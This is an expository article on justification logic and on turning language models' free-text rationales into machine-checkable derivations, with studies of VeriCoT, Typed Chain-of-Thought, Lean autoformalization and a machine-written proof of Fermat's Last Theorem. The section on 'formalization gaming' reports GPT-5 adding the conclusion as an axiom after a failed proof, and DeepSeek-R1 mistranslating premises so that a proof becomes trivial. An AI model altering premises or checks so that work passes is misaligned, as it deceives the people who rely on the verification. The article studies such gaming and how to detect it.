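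Philosophers call a context hyperintensional if replacing a sentence in it with a logically equivalent one can change whether the whole statement is true. Proofs are a clear case. Fermat's Last Theorem and 0 = 0 are equivalent because both are provable, but a proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A hyperintensional logical framework for deontic reasons* (2019) argues that reasons for action are hyperintensional too.

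This fineness causes problems with free text. "Payment is due within 30 days" and "the customer has 30 days to pay" give the same reason in different words. If a program formalizes them as two sentences, B and B′, then y:B does not imply y:B′. Someone who asks a language model the same question twice may therefore get two terms that don't match, even though any reader would call the reasons the same.

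The encyclopedia replies that the logic can connect equivalent sentences if someone supplies a justification for the equivalence. Suppose u justifies X ↔ Y and v justifies X. With a constant c for the axiom (X ↔ Y) → (X → Y), application gives ((c·u)·v):Y. When LP or J can prove the equivalence, as it can for P and P ∧ P, internalization builds u out of constants. The term then shows what each restatement requires, which is an advantage for proofs. But no logic proves that two English sentences mean the same. For B and B′, u would be another premise term, representing a reason to accept the paraphrase. Alternatively, the program could translate both sentences as B. The formulas would then match, and the translation check would have to catch any mistake about what the sentences mean.

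Other philosophers doubt that reasons should be so sensitive to wording. Timothy Williamson objects that theories with very fine distinctions may overfit, matching errors in our judgements as a statistical model with too many parameters matches noise. Berto (2024), in *Hyperintensionality and overfitting*, answers with a middle position, in which a sentence's content is its topic together with the set of worlds where it is true. Then P and P ∧ P can have the same content, because repeating a sentence does not change its topic, while Fermat's Last Theorem and 0 = 0 can still differ because their topics do.

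Rossi (2025), in *Hyperintensional epistemic justification*, applies topics to justification. In this account, a person needs to grasp only part of a sentence's topic to have a justification for it, and justification extends to whatever follows in Strong Kleene logic, which has a third truth value besides true and false. In that logic, P implies P ∧ P but does not imply every classical tautology. This is closer to how people treat reasons in conversation. The dispute is still open. In *Hyperintensionality*, a debate with Williamson, Fine (2026) describes working on modal logic for twenty years before deciding that it was not good enough.

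A coarser account of content would make fewer paraphrases count as different reasons, but it would not make the premises safer. Artemov describes "sharp" models, in which s·t justifies only what modus ponens yields from s and t. In J without sums, the value of every compound term in these models is determined by which atomic sentences are true and what each variable and constant justifies. The constants get their values from the list of axioms, but we can choose the values of the variables freely. Artemov leaves open whether a person can check that a justification supports its sentence, or that it produces knowledge. So realization still supplies a correct term for every theorem of K, and a program can still check the steps in that term. But when y is a web page, y:B is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever decided that the page supports B.

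## What happens when reasons are uncertain or can be defeated?

Most everyday reasons support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Learning that Tweety is a bird gives us a reason to think that Tweety flies, but we lose that reason if we then learn that Tweety is a penguin. The application axiom cannot represent this loss, because extra premises never remove a conclusion in J or LP. If r is a reason for Bird and s is a reason for Bird → Flies, the axiom gives (s·r):Flies. If we add t:Penguin and u:(Penguin → ¬Flies), it also gives (u·t):¬Flies, but the first conclusion stays. J has no rule for preferring one reason to the other, and in LP factivity gives both Flies and ¬Flies, which is a contradiction.

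We could replace s with a reason for "birds that are not penguins fly", but ostriches and birds with broken wings don't fly either. We would have to list every exception and then show that Tweety is none of them before concluding that Tweety flies.

### Rules with exceptions

In 1980 Raymond Reiter introduced default logic, whose rules apply unless something blocks them. One such rule is "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that x flies, conclude that x flies". If we add a similar rule that penguins don't fly, and the facts that Tweety is a bird and a penguin, we get two possible sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions. Tweety flies in one but not in the other, and nothing in the logic favours the one where Tweety doesn't fly. Later versions solved this by ranking the rules, but the ranking came from outside the logic.

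Pandžić (2022), in *A logic of defeasible argumentation*, combined default rules with justification terms. His rules have this form:

From t:F, if it is consistent to assume (u·t):G, conclude (u·t):G.

The term u·t looks like the result of applying the application axiom to u:(F → G), but nobody has established that formula. Pandžić calls this formula the rule's warrant, a word he takes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Since u names the step from F to G, other reasons can attack that step.

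In *Toward learning and reasoning in first-order justification logic* (Pandžić, 2025), a paper in the workshop volume *Logics for New-Generation AI* (Liao, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), he uses three such rules for Tweety:

1. From r:Bird, conclude (s·r):Flies.
2. From t:Penguin, conclude (u·t):¬Flies.
3. From t:Penguin, conclude (v·t):¬s:(Bird → Flies).

Rules 1 and 2 alone produce the same two extensions as Reiter's logic. Rule 3 adds a reason to deny that s justifies the step from "bird" to "flies" in Tweety's case. This leaves only one extension, in which Tweety is a bird and a penguin and does not fly. The general rule can still be used for other birds.

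Rules 2 and 3 attack the first conclusion in different ways, which the philosopher John Pollock called rebutting and undercutting. A rebutting reason supports the opposite conclusion. An undercutting reason attacks the step from the original reason to the conclusion, and leaves the conclusion open. In Pollock's example, a table looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. Learning that the factory painted it white would rebut that conclusion. Learning that the room has red lighting would undercut the step from looking red to being red, because a white table would look red too. For the invoice, a bank record of payment on 1 April would rebut the claim that it was overdue, while a warning that the scanner misreads dates would undercut the step from the scanned date to the real one.

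### Which reasons survive

Pandžić starts from the logic JT, which has factivity but not the checking axiom. The procedure in his 2022 paper has four steps:

1. Collect the known facts and everything that follows from them in JT.
2. Apply the default rules one at a time. A rule may be applied if its premise is in the collection and the negation of its conclusion is not. Continue until no rule is left to apply, and repeat for every possible order.
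3. Among the collected conclusions, look for sets that contain no undercutting reason against their own members, and that undercut every outside reason that undercuts one of them. These sets are called admissible.
4. Keep the largest admissible sets and add their logical consequences. The results are the preferred extensions.

The table example has three rules, based on the table's red look, the lighting and the factory colour. The rules for the look and the factory colour cannot both apply, because their conclusions contradict each other. This leaves four possible orders for applying the rules, which produce two collections of reasons. The first contains the look and the lighting. The lighting undercuts the look as a reason for "red", and nothing defends that reason. The second contains the lighting and the factory colour, which don't conflict, so both survive. The only preferred extension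 contains the conclusions that the table is not red and that its look was no guide to its colour.

Pandžić proves that every set of facts and default rules has at least one preferred extension. A stable extension meets a stricter standard, because it must undercut every reason it leaves out, and sometimes none exists. In another of Pollock's examples, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, but he becomes unreliable around pink elephants, so accepting his report gives us a reason to reject it.

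Artemov's realization theorem doesn't apply to these conclusions because they are not theorems. They depend on a particular list of facts and rules, and a new fact can remove them. The modal logic T is still the counterpart of JT itself. Pandžić also uses the word "realization", but in a different sense, to mean assigning justification formulas to the points of a graph whose arrows show which arguments attack which.

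A program can check that a term uses only the listed rules. It can also check that a set of reasons defends itself, but only with the complete list of facts and rules, not from the term alone. A proof term such as (d·e)·h remains a proof whatever else we learn, whereas s·r stops being an acceptable reason once rule 3 is added. Applying a default also requires showing that something does *not* follow, which is generally much harder than checking a term. A program also cannot account for exceptions that nobody has written down.

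### Attaching weights to reasons

In *A Logic of Weighted Reasons for Explainable Inference in AI*, Pandžić and Graff (2024) propose two methods for comparing the strength of conflicting reasons in systems that combine neural networks with logic. Both attach numbers to justification terms. The first takes the values of reasons only from the extensions, so the procedure that builds these consistent sets determines which reasons count. The second applies all the available default rules at once, pools the reasons for and against each proposition, and compares them directly, so it can count a reason that the first method blocks.

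Pandžić's 2025 paper shows what the inputs might look like. One neural network examines a photograph of a traffic sign and gives a probability of 0.85 that it is red. Another gives 0.95 that it is an octagon. These numbers become the weights of two terms, t_colour for Red and t_shape for Octagon, and two default rules lead from them to the conclusion that it is a stop sign:

- (u₁·t_colour):Stop
- (u₂·t_shape):Stop

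If the sign turns out to be orange, another rule identifies it as a warning about hazardous materials, which undercuts the step from Octagon to Stop. According to Pandžić, a "Yield" sign in Romania can be mostly red, so learning that the photograph was taken there undercuts the step from Red to Stop. He suggests that an undercutting reason lowers the weight of the reason it attacks, and that a reason fails when its weight falls below some threshold, but he leaves open exactly how the weights should change. Until someone specifies this, a checker can confirm which steps led to "Stop" but cannot recompute the final weight.

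The 0.85 is also the network's confidence that the sign is red. How often red signs are stop signs is a different number, which belongs to u₁. *Inductive learning with first-order justification logic* (Pandžić, 2024) proposes learning the weights of default rules from data.

### Confidence that something is a reason

Other logicians put numbers into the formulas themselves. In the system of Milnikel (2013), in *The Logic of Uncertain Justifications*, we can state "I have degree r of confidence that t is evidence for F", which we can write as t:_r F. The central rule multiplies the degrees:

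s:_r (F → G) → (t:_q F → (s·t):_{r·q} G)

If we are 90% confident in each of two inputs, multiplying gives 81% confidence in the result. For probabilities, this is correct only if the inputs are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other.

Ioannis Kokkinis, Zoran Ognjanović and Thomas Studer kept t:F unchanged and added an operator P≥r, read "the probability is at least r". *The Complexity of Probabilistic Justification Logic* (2017) defines their fullest system, PPJ, by adding the axioms of J to a logic of probability. The operator can go outside or inside a justification:

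- P≥0.95(t:F) means that t is a reason for F with probability at least 95%.
- t:(P≥0.95 F) means that t is a reason to think F at least 95% probable, as a weather forecast might be.

The application axiom of J is certain in PPJ, so any doubt about the result comes from the inputs. From P≥r(s:(F → G)) and P≥q(t:F), we can infer P≥(r+q−1)((s·t):G) if r+q−1 is not negative. This holds whether or not the inputs are independent. Kokkinis and his co-authors showed that three of Milnikel's four axioms are theorems in their approach, and that the fourth holds if we also assume independence.

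In both approaches, confidence that t is a reason for F is different from confidence in F. Since J lacks factivity, P≥0.95(t:F) gives no lower bound on the probability of F. We may be almost certain that a web page states a 30-day payment period and have no idea whether the page is right. Joseph Lurie's *Probabilistic Justification Logic* (2018) starts from the observation that evidence rarely guarantees truth, and rejects both Milnikel's system and that of Kokkinis and his co-authors as models of such evidence.

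### Ten premises at 95%

Suppose an argument needs ten premises, each 95% reliable, and every step is valid. The table gives the probability that all the premises are true. This is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, which might also be true for some other reason. In the last row, we instead grade the conclusion by its weakest premise.

| Rule | 2 premises | 10 premises | 20 premises |
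|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum: subtract 5 points per premise | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Independent premises: multiply | 90.25% | about 60% | about 36% |
| Weakest premise: take the lowest grade | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If ten independent premises each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. Without assuming independence, the guaranteed minimum is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which occurs when no two errors overlap. A raffle with 20 tickets and one winner is an example of this worst case. Each ticket has a 95% chance of losing, but the chance that ten given tickets all lose is only 50%, and the 20 tickets cannot all lose.

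The weakest-premise rule appears in possibilistic logics and in some fuzzy logics. The highest possible probability that all ten premises are true is 95%, and that figure is correct only if they are all true or all false together. This could happen if ten figures came from one invoice that is either genuine or forged. The rule also makes sense for grades such as "high" and "low", which cannot be multiplied and which some proposals for AI systems use to rank sources. But if someone reads the grade as a probability, a long argument will look far safer than it is.

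The realization theorem for J is still useful in these calculations. PPJ assigns probability 1 to a realized formula such as x:D ∧ y:(D → O) → (y·x):O from the invoice example, so (y·x):O is at least as probable as the conjunction of the two premises. Whether a realization theorem holds for all of PPJ, or for Milnikel's logic, appears to be open. The 2017 definition of PPJ also omits the + operation. Without +, some theorems cannot be realized with separate variables for separate premises.

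A program can check the term and redo the arithmetic, but the 95% figures and any assumption of independence must come from elsewhere. Derivations in PPJ are also a problem because one of its rules has infinitely many premises. If the probability of A is below 1/n for every positive whole number n, it must be zero, but no finite number of these premises is enough to show that. A derivation that uses this rule therefore isn't a finite list of lines. PPJ is still decidable, so a program can determine whether a formula is a theorem. Kokkinis showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for S4.

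### Why + adds no strength

Pandžić joins the two reasons for the stop sign into (u₁·t_colour) + (u₂·t_shape) and suggests that the system would then infer "Stop" with "greater confidence". The sum axiom does not support this. It gives x:F → (x+y):F for any y, even one that has nothing to do with F. This guarantees that x+y is still a reason for F, but not that it is a stronger reason than x.

In default justification logic, a new reason y can undercut x, an existing reason for F, and x+y should then no longer count as a reason for F. Pandžić therefore drops the sum condition when he tests whether a set of reasons is free of conflict.

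Suppose two witnesses make statements x and y, each supporting F, and each witness is accurate with probability 60%. In Lehmann and Studer's models, a reason is the set of worlds it leaves open, so the combined reason x+y leaves open only the worlds that both x and y allow. The probability of x+y is the probability that both witnesses are accurate, which is 36% if they are independent and never more than 60%. Combining the statements this way lets us draw more conclusions, because we can use everything either witness states, but it doesn't make any of those conclusions more probable.

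To strengthen the case for F, we need the probability that *at least one* witness is accurate, which is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% if they are independent. This requires a different operation, the union x∪y, whose axiom is x:F ∧ y:F → (x∪y):F. Both x and y must be reasons for F, so the shopping list no longer qualifies. If the second witness only repeats the first, the probability stays at 60%.

Other papers represent added strength differently. Mohammadi and Studer's *Bayesian Confirmation and Justifications* introduces terms for evidence that makes a proposition more probable. Leitgeb's *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons* gives each reason a numerical strength and adds the strengths of reasons that do not overlap, though someone still has to decide whether they overlap. The total determines how much the odds of a proposition change. If each unit of strength triples the odds, for example,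 one reason of strength 1 raises the probability from 50% to 75%, and two such reasons together raise it to 90%.

### Combining several arguments

Artemov applied the union operation to whole arguments in 2016. Lehmann and Studer describe his method, which starts from a set of premises, a reason for each, and a conclusion X that follows from them. Each reason is an event in the sense of probability theory, and whenever the event occurs, the premise is true. The method has two steps:

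1. Find every subset of the premises that implies X. For each subset, take the intersection of its reasons, which is the event that they all hold.
2. Take the union of these intersections.

The probability of the result is the best lower bound for X that the reasons justify.

For the invoice, x and y are again the reasons for D and D → O, the argument from the dates, and z and w are the reasons for S and S → O, the argument from the stamp. Either pair of premises implies O, and larger sets of premises add nothing, so the combined reason is (x∩y) ∪ (z∩w). If each reason holds with probability 90% and all four are independent, each argument holds with probability 81%, and at least one of them holds with probability 1 − 0.19 × 0.19, or about 96%. Without independence, we can guarantee only that at least one holds with probability 80% or more.

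The method also works when documents contradict each other. The supplier's web page and the contract together imply every proposition X, but the intersection of the two reasons is empty, so it adds nothing to the union.

Artemov's logic for this method has no realization theorem like the one for LP. It includes a term 0, which stands for the impossible event, and an axiom 0:F for every propositional formula F. Replacing 0 with a box would give □F for every F, which no sensible modal logic proves. The terms also apply only to propositional formulas, so nothing in the logic corresponds to □□A. Because 0 is a reason for every propositional formula, the existence of a reason means little here, and what matters is how probable the reason is.

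A program can check that each subset implies X and can compute the probability of their union if it has the joint probabilities of the reasons. Ten premises have 1,024 subsets, but the program can skip some and still get a valid lower bound, because omitting subsets never raises the result. The program cannot determine from the terms whether the reasons are independent. If a clerk stamped the invoice after reading the same dates, an error in the dates would affect both arguments, and the figure of 96% would be too high.

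## What goes wrong when a free-text rationale is turned into a derivation?

Calculations with reasons start from formulas such as x:D, but a language model writes sentences. Automatic translation of sentences into formulas is called autoformalization, and another language model now usually does it. The step check then applies to the second model's formulas, which may not mean the same thing as the original text.

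### The invoice example in full

The model's reason was: "The invoice was issued on 3 March and payment is due within 30 days, so on 10 April it was overdue." Let D now stand for the issue date and the payment terms together. As before, U is "nobody had paid by 10 April" and O is "the invoice was overdue on 10 April". The invoice and the contract provide a reason for D, which we can call x. The word "so" relies on a rule, which is that an invoice with these dates and terms is overdue if nobody has paid it. Let r be a reason for that rule. The translation gives:

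1. x:D
2. r:(D → (U → O))
3. (r·x):(U → O) (application axiom, lines 1 and 2)

The checker stops here. It has a reason for "if nobody had paid, the invoice was overdue", but none for "nobody had paid". With one more premise it can finish:

4. u:U
5. ((r·x)·u):O (application axiom, lines 3 and 4)

Nothing in the rationale corresponds to line 4, so we need to know who supplied it. The file may have contained a payment record that the model left out of the rationale because it seemed obvious. Then u stands for real evidence, and the rationale is only incomplete. Or the file may have had no payment record, and the translator added line 4 because the derivation needed it. The checker accepts the same five lines in both cases.

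A translator can also hide the gap so well that the term shows no trace of it:

- It can replace the rule with s:(D → O), which makes an invoice overdue whenever the payment period has passed. Then (s·x):O follows, but the rule also covers invoices that the customer has paid.
- It can define D as "the due date passed without payment". Then D → O is a good rule, but x concerns only the dates and is no longer a reason for D.

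People fill gaps like this whenever they read charitably, and a language model told to produce a working derivation may well do the same. Filling the gap is useful if we only want to know whether the invoice was overdue, but it hides whether the model gave a sufficient reason. A format for checkable reasons could at least attach a source to every premise term, such as "sentence 1", "contract, page 2" or "added by the translator". With the last label on u:U, a reader would know which premise to look into.

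### Having the model write for the checker

The translator has less to do if the model writes its reasons in a format that a program can read. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, tried this with GPT-5. The method is based on the Curry-Howard idea that a valid argument is a program with correct types. Perrier prompted GPT-5 to label each step with a rule, as in "Compute-Add: 6+7=13", and to write out its premises, operations and answer as a small program. A checker then tested whether each operation had inputs of the right type, and whether a chain of operations connected the numbers in the question to the answer. A stricter version also checked units, so that a program could not add dollars to a number of fruit.

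In one problem, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 more fruit scattered over it. The program multiplied 6 by 20 and added 67, which gives 187. Adding all three numbers to get 93 would have been just as correct in types and units, because all three are counts. Correct types and units show that a calculation is well formed, but not that it fits the problem.

Perrier used 199 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Of the runs that the checker certified, 87.2% had the right answer (511 of 586), compared with 40.9% of the runs it rejected (251 of 614). The checker's stricter version gave 91.6% and 42.4%. These figures measure whether the answers were right, not whether the reasons were good. The looser version could certify a run in which only 30% of the steps had valid inputs, as long as some path led to the answer.

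A vote among the certified runs gave the right answer on 69.8% of the problems, against 19.6% for a baseline in which GPT-5 gave only answers. Some of this gain would probably have appeared without a checker, because writing out the steps helps models. When Perrier included every run in the vote, certified or not, the score was 35.7%. This is a fairer baseline, and it suggests that selecting the certified runs helped.

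The same model wrote both the program and the chain of thought, but in about a fifth of the certified runs, fewer than half of the program's operations matched the chain of thought. Perrier also concedes that the written steps may not have produced the model's answer, which is for the faithfulness check to test.

### Checking ordinary prose

Most rationales don't come in a checker's format. The system VeriCoT, which Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) describe in *VERICOT*, takes an ordinary chain of thought and processes it one step at a time:

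1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic.
2. A solver called Z3 tests whether the formula follows from what the system has already accepted, contradicts it, or does neither.
3. If it does neither, a language model looks for further premises in the question, in the source document or in common sense, and translates those too. The solver then tests whether they are consistent with the rest and whether the step now follows.
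4. As an option, a language model judges whether the added premises are acceptable.

A rationale passes if every step follows once the system has added any missing premises. In the paper's example, the first step is that Charlie was born in 2005, and the second is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The second doesn't follow from the first alone, so the system adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

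Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had made Charlie "at most 15", the system would have reported a contradiction with this premise. It would not have, because someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The solver would have found the step neither proved nor contradicted, and the system would have started looking for premises to support it. This small slip shows how easily even the translator's designers can misread what a formula rules out.

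For the invoice, VeriCoT would notice that O does not follow from the dates and would look for something like U. It would also record whether U came from a document or from common sense, so a reader could see who had supplied u. The results show how often rationales need this kind of help:

| | Rule puzzles (ProofWriter) | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Tax law (SARA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
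| Rationales that passed when the system could not add premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Right answers among rationales that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers among all rationales | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |

Very few rationales passed on their own. Most of those that passed needed premises that the checking system had added. Among rationales that passed, the share of right answers was 18 points above average for the rule puzzles but only three points above average for the biomedical questions. In tax law, 80% of the answers were right but only 15.2% of the rationales passed, so a failed check is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

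A language model acting as judge accepted 84% to 93% of the added common-sense premises as reasonable, depending on the dataset, but rated only 77% to 81% of them necessary. Feng and colleagues also showed the model that wrote each rationale what had failed and let it rewrite the rationale. The new version may be a better argument, but it is no longer the reason the model first gave. After rewriting, the pass rate on the rule puzzles rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of right answers among those that passed fell from 94.1% to 90.1%.

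### Starting from translated premises

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) checks proofs against a translation of the problem instead of a translation of the rationale. It uses logic problems whose answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". The system turns the problem's premises into Lean axioms and its question into a statement P. The model then writes three arguments: one for P and one for ¬P, each with a Lean proof, and a third that the premises settle neither. Lean checks the two proofs. During training, the model receives a separate reward for each argument, so that a right answer does not make up for a bad proof. During testing, it can use Lean's error messages to revise a failed proof up to three times.

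Here the problem supplies the premises, so the model does not have to find any in common sense. But AI tools wrote the formal versions, and Chen and colleagues kept a problem only if Lean accepted its formal version. Where the known answer was "true" or "false", Lean also had to accept a proof of that answer. If the axioms of such a problem are consistent, no proof of the opposite answer can exist, so the filter guarantees that an accepted proof gives the right answer. Nobody can apply this filter to a problem whose answer is unknown.

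With the formal versions, the average accuracy of the small open model Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks rose from 80.7% to 90.0%. The complete system reached 96.5%. Over rounds of repair, the share of formal versions that Lean accepted rose from 58.0% to 99.6%, and the share of accepted proofs from 42.3% to 76.4%. Lean's acceptance of a formal version shows only that its declarations and types are in order. Chen and colleagues state in an appendix that a checked proof does not establish that the formulas have the right meaning. They add that two failed proofs do not show that the answer is "unknown", since the model may have missed a proof that exists.

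### How often translations are wrong

To measure translation errors, researchers need correct translations to compare with, but the standard datasets contain many wrong ones. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 entries from FOLIO, a collection of short stories and conclusions that experts had translated into first-order logic, and 100 entries from MALLS, which GPT-4 had generated. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. They also found that 17.8% of the original sentences in FOLIO and 51% in MALLS were ambiguous, meaning that at least two formulas with different meanings were defensible.

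The error rate per sentence is lower than these figures suggest, because some FOLIO entries contain a whole story of about six sentences, and one bad formula makes the entry wrong. Still, the errors had made models look worse at translation in earlier tests. When Brunello and colleagues scored three models against corrected FOLIO entries, the models' accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points. The best of them, Gemma 4 31B, went from 50.9% to 74.2%, but it still missed the corrected formula about a quarter of the time.

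*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. A GPT-5.2 agent could search for definitions, request drafts from a specialized model and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as well formed, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the text. Human reviewers examined the 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. So for nearly a quarter of the 227 statements, the agent wrote valid Lean code that did not match the textbook.

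One of the textbook statements is that a nonempty set of n×n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation, but it is false. Lean's mathematical library gives every matrix an "inverse", which is the zero matrix if the matrix cannot be inverted. A set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity.

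Lean's error messages increased the number of faithful translations the agent wrote, but also greatly increased the number of unfaithful ones. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that Lean accepted, and the judges rejected 9 of them. With error messages alone, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. The judges accepted 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Difficult statements probably take more steps, so the repairs may not cause the lower acceptance rate, but a long series of repairs is at least a warning sign.

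The newest models do much better. Without tools, Lean accepted 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 of the two models' translations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed these rejections and attributed only four to translation errors, and the rest to mistakes by the judge or problems with the textbook statement. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. The true number of errors is probably higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the review had missed about one in six errors when Zhang and colleagues tested it against human labels. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

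Mistranslation may be becoming rare in textbook mathematics, but it is less clear that this carries over to invoices and contracts. A mathematician's "group" or "continuous" has an exact counterpart in Lean's library, whereas a translator has to invent a formal counterpart for "overdue" or "payment".

### Changing the premises to get a proof

Some translation errors allow a proof that a faithful translation would not. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, call this "formalization gaming" and define it by its effect, without assuming that the model intends it. They had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove them.

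Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when a model wrote the translation and the proof together. In one test, they told the models which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models still usually reported failure when the premises did not support the answer.

The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages. The model first translated the problem, and then had to prove the result without changing the axioms. GPT-5 added axioms anyway, 107 times in 909 runs. Of the 105 additions that Kim and colleagues analysed, 59 were the conclusion itself, which makes the proof trivial. This tended to happen after a legitimate attempt at a proof had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage, but it made translation errors in the first, which are harder to detect.

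One problem, like the invoice example, lacks a premise it needs. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, but no premise connects Tokyo with those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, as a statement about Tokyo, and could not derive the conclusion. It then added the conclusion as an axiom, but still reported its answer as "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, which made it the same formula as the conclusion. Its chain of thought includes the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

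A program can catch what GPT-5 did by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. It can also prevent this by taking only the proof from the model's response and attaching it to the original formal statement, which discards any changes the model made to the premises. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) uses this second method. Neither method would catch DeepSeek-R1's error, because the formal version was already wrong before the proof. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge also missed that error.

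### Reviewing the translation

Researchers who build these systems can reply that translation errors are ordinary errors that more checking will reduce, and there is good evidence for this. In their audit of FOLIO and MALLS, Brunello and colleagues had Gemma 4 mark each formula as right, wrong or uncertain, so that a human reviewer could start with the suspicious ones. They simulated a reviewer who corrects every error he or she sees. To bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy, this reviewer had to check about 20% of the entries, compared with 76% when checking in random order. For MALLS, checking about 5% was enough. Gemma marked around half of the formulas as right, and more than 97% of those were.

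Requiring two judges to agree also works fairly well. When both judges in Zhang and colleagues' study accepted a translation, human reviewers agreed in 67 of 70 cases for the GPT-5.2 agent and in 44 of 46 for another system, or about 96%. But an argument usually has several premises, and each needs a correct translation. If each translation has a 96% chance of being correct and errors are independent, ten premises will all be translated correctly only about 66% of the time.

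Another method is to translate the text several times and compare the results. A program can also turn the formula back into prose, translate that prose again, and use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. Comparison is difficult when the translations use different vocabularies. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam". One translation treats exams as objects that students can pass, while another uses a single predicate for "passed some exam". Both are defensible, but the second can't express which exam a student passed.

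More review has diminishing returns. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than an independent person's. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that extra reasoning sometimes led models to replace a correct translation with a wrong one. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In one of the audits by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on between 76% and 91% of the translations.

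A judge's rejections also become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, Zhang and colleagues calculate that 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are bad, just 8% of the rejections are real errors, so anyone who checks the rejections will spend most of their time on good translations.

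### Why a proof cannot certify the translation

A rationale translated with the wrong quantifier or predicate still gives a well-formed formula, so parsers and theorem provers do not detect the error automatically, as *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out. Better review lowers the error rate, but a reviewer must still judge whether the formula matches the rationale's meaning, and no derivation can replace that judgement.

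In their survey of autoformalization, Brunello and colleagues divide the vocabulary of a translation into symbols, labels that give each symbol its meaning in ordinary language, and background axioms. In the invoice example, U is a symbol, "nobody had paid by 10 April" is its label, and D → (U → O) is a background axiom. The checker never uses the labels, so it would accept the same five lines if the label of U were "somebody printed the invoice on blue paper".

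Bringing the label into the logic does not remove the need to judge it. Let T stand for "the formula U means that nobody had paid by 10 April", and let m be a reason for T. In LP we can add m:T as a premise and draw conclusions from it. But T is another symbol with its own label, and m is another premise term, so someone still has to judge whether T has the meaning given in its label and whether m is a good reason for it. The checking operation does not help, because !t concerns only the term t and the formula it proves, not an English sentence.

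A program can derive consequences for people to judge. Suppose the translator used the rule D → O. The program can apply it to an invoice that has the same dates but that the customer paid on 1 April, and conclude that this invoice was overdue on 10 April. Anyone who sees that result will know the rule is wrong. A solver can also find contradictions between the translated documents, or prove that two translations are equivalent. But equivalent translations can share a mistake. If both count calendar days and the contract means working days, the solver will still prove them equivalent, and only someone who knows what the contract means will notice the error.

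## Where are AI systems' reasons already checked by machine?

Machine checking has gone furthest in mathematics because an AI system can write its argument as a formal derivation from the start. Nobody has to translate the steps, so a translation error can enter only through the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. Claims about the world also need evidence, and a few researchers have proposed ways to connect formal reasoning to data tables or web pages.

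### Proofs too long to read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and in August 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the first complete version that a computer can check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days on a simplified version of Wiles's argument, with occasional advice from a researcher about which part to do next. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a longer account, reports 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The only Lean code that people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem.

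The agents divided the proof into pieces on a platform called Prove2Me. Each piece has a statement and a proof, and the platform checks the proof assuming the statements it cites are true. In LP's notation, if the proof of B cites A, the platform has confirmed x:A → t(x):B, where x stands for a proof of A that may not exist yet. Checking each piece separately isn't enough, because if the proof of A also cited B, both would pass but neither would be proved. One agent's status report, written 25 minutes after the last piece passed, listed what a second check still had to establish, including that the citations weren't circular.

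Anthropic's team then recompiled every piece and built them all as a single Lean project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. They also ran a program called the comparator. According to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, it checks that a proof establishes the same statement as a reference file, uses only permitted axioms, and passes Lean's kernel. Finally, nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in another programming language, accepted every declaration. Building the project from scratch takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores.

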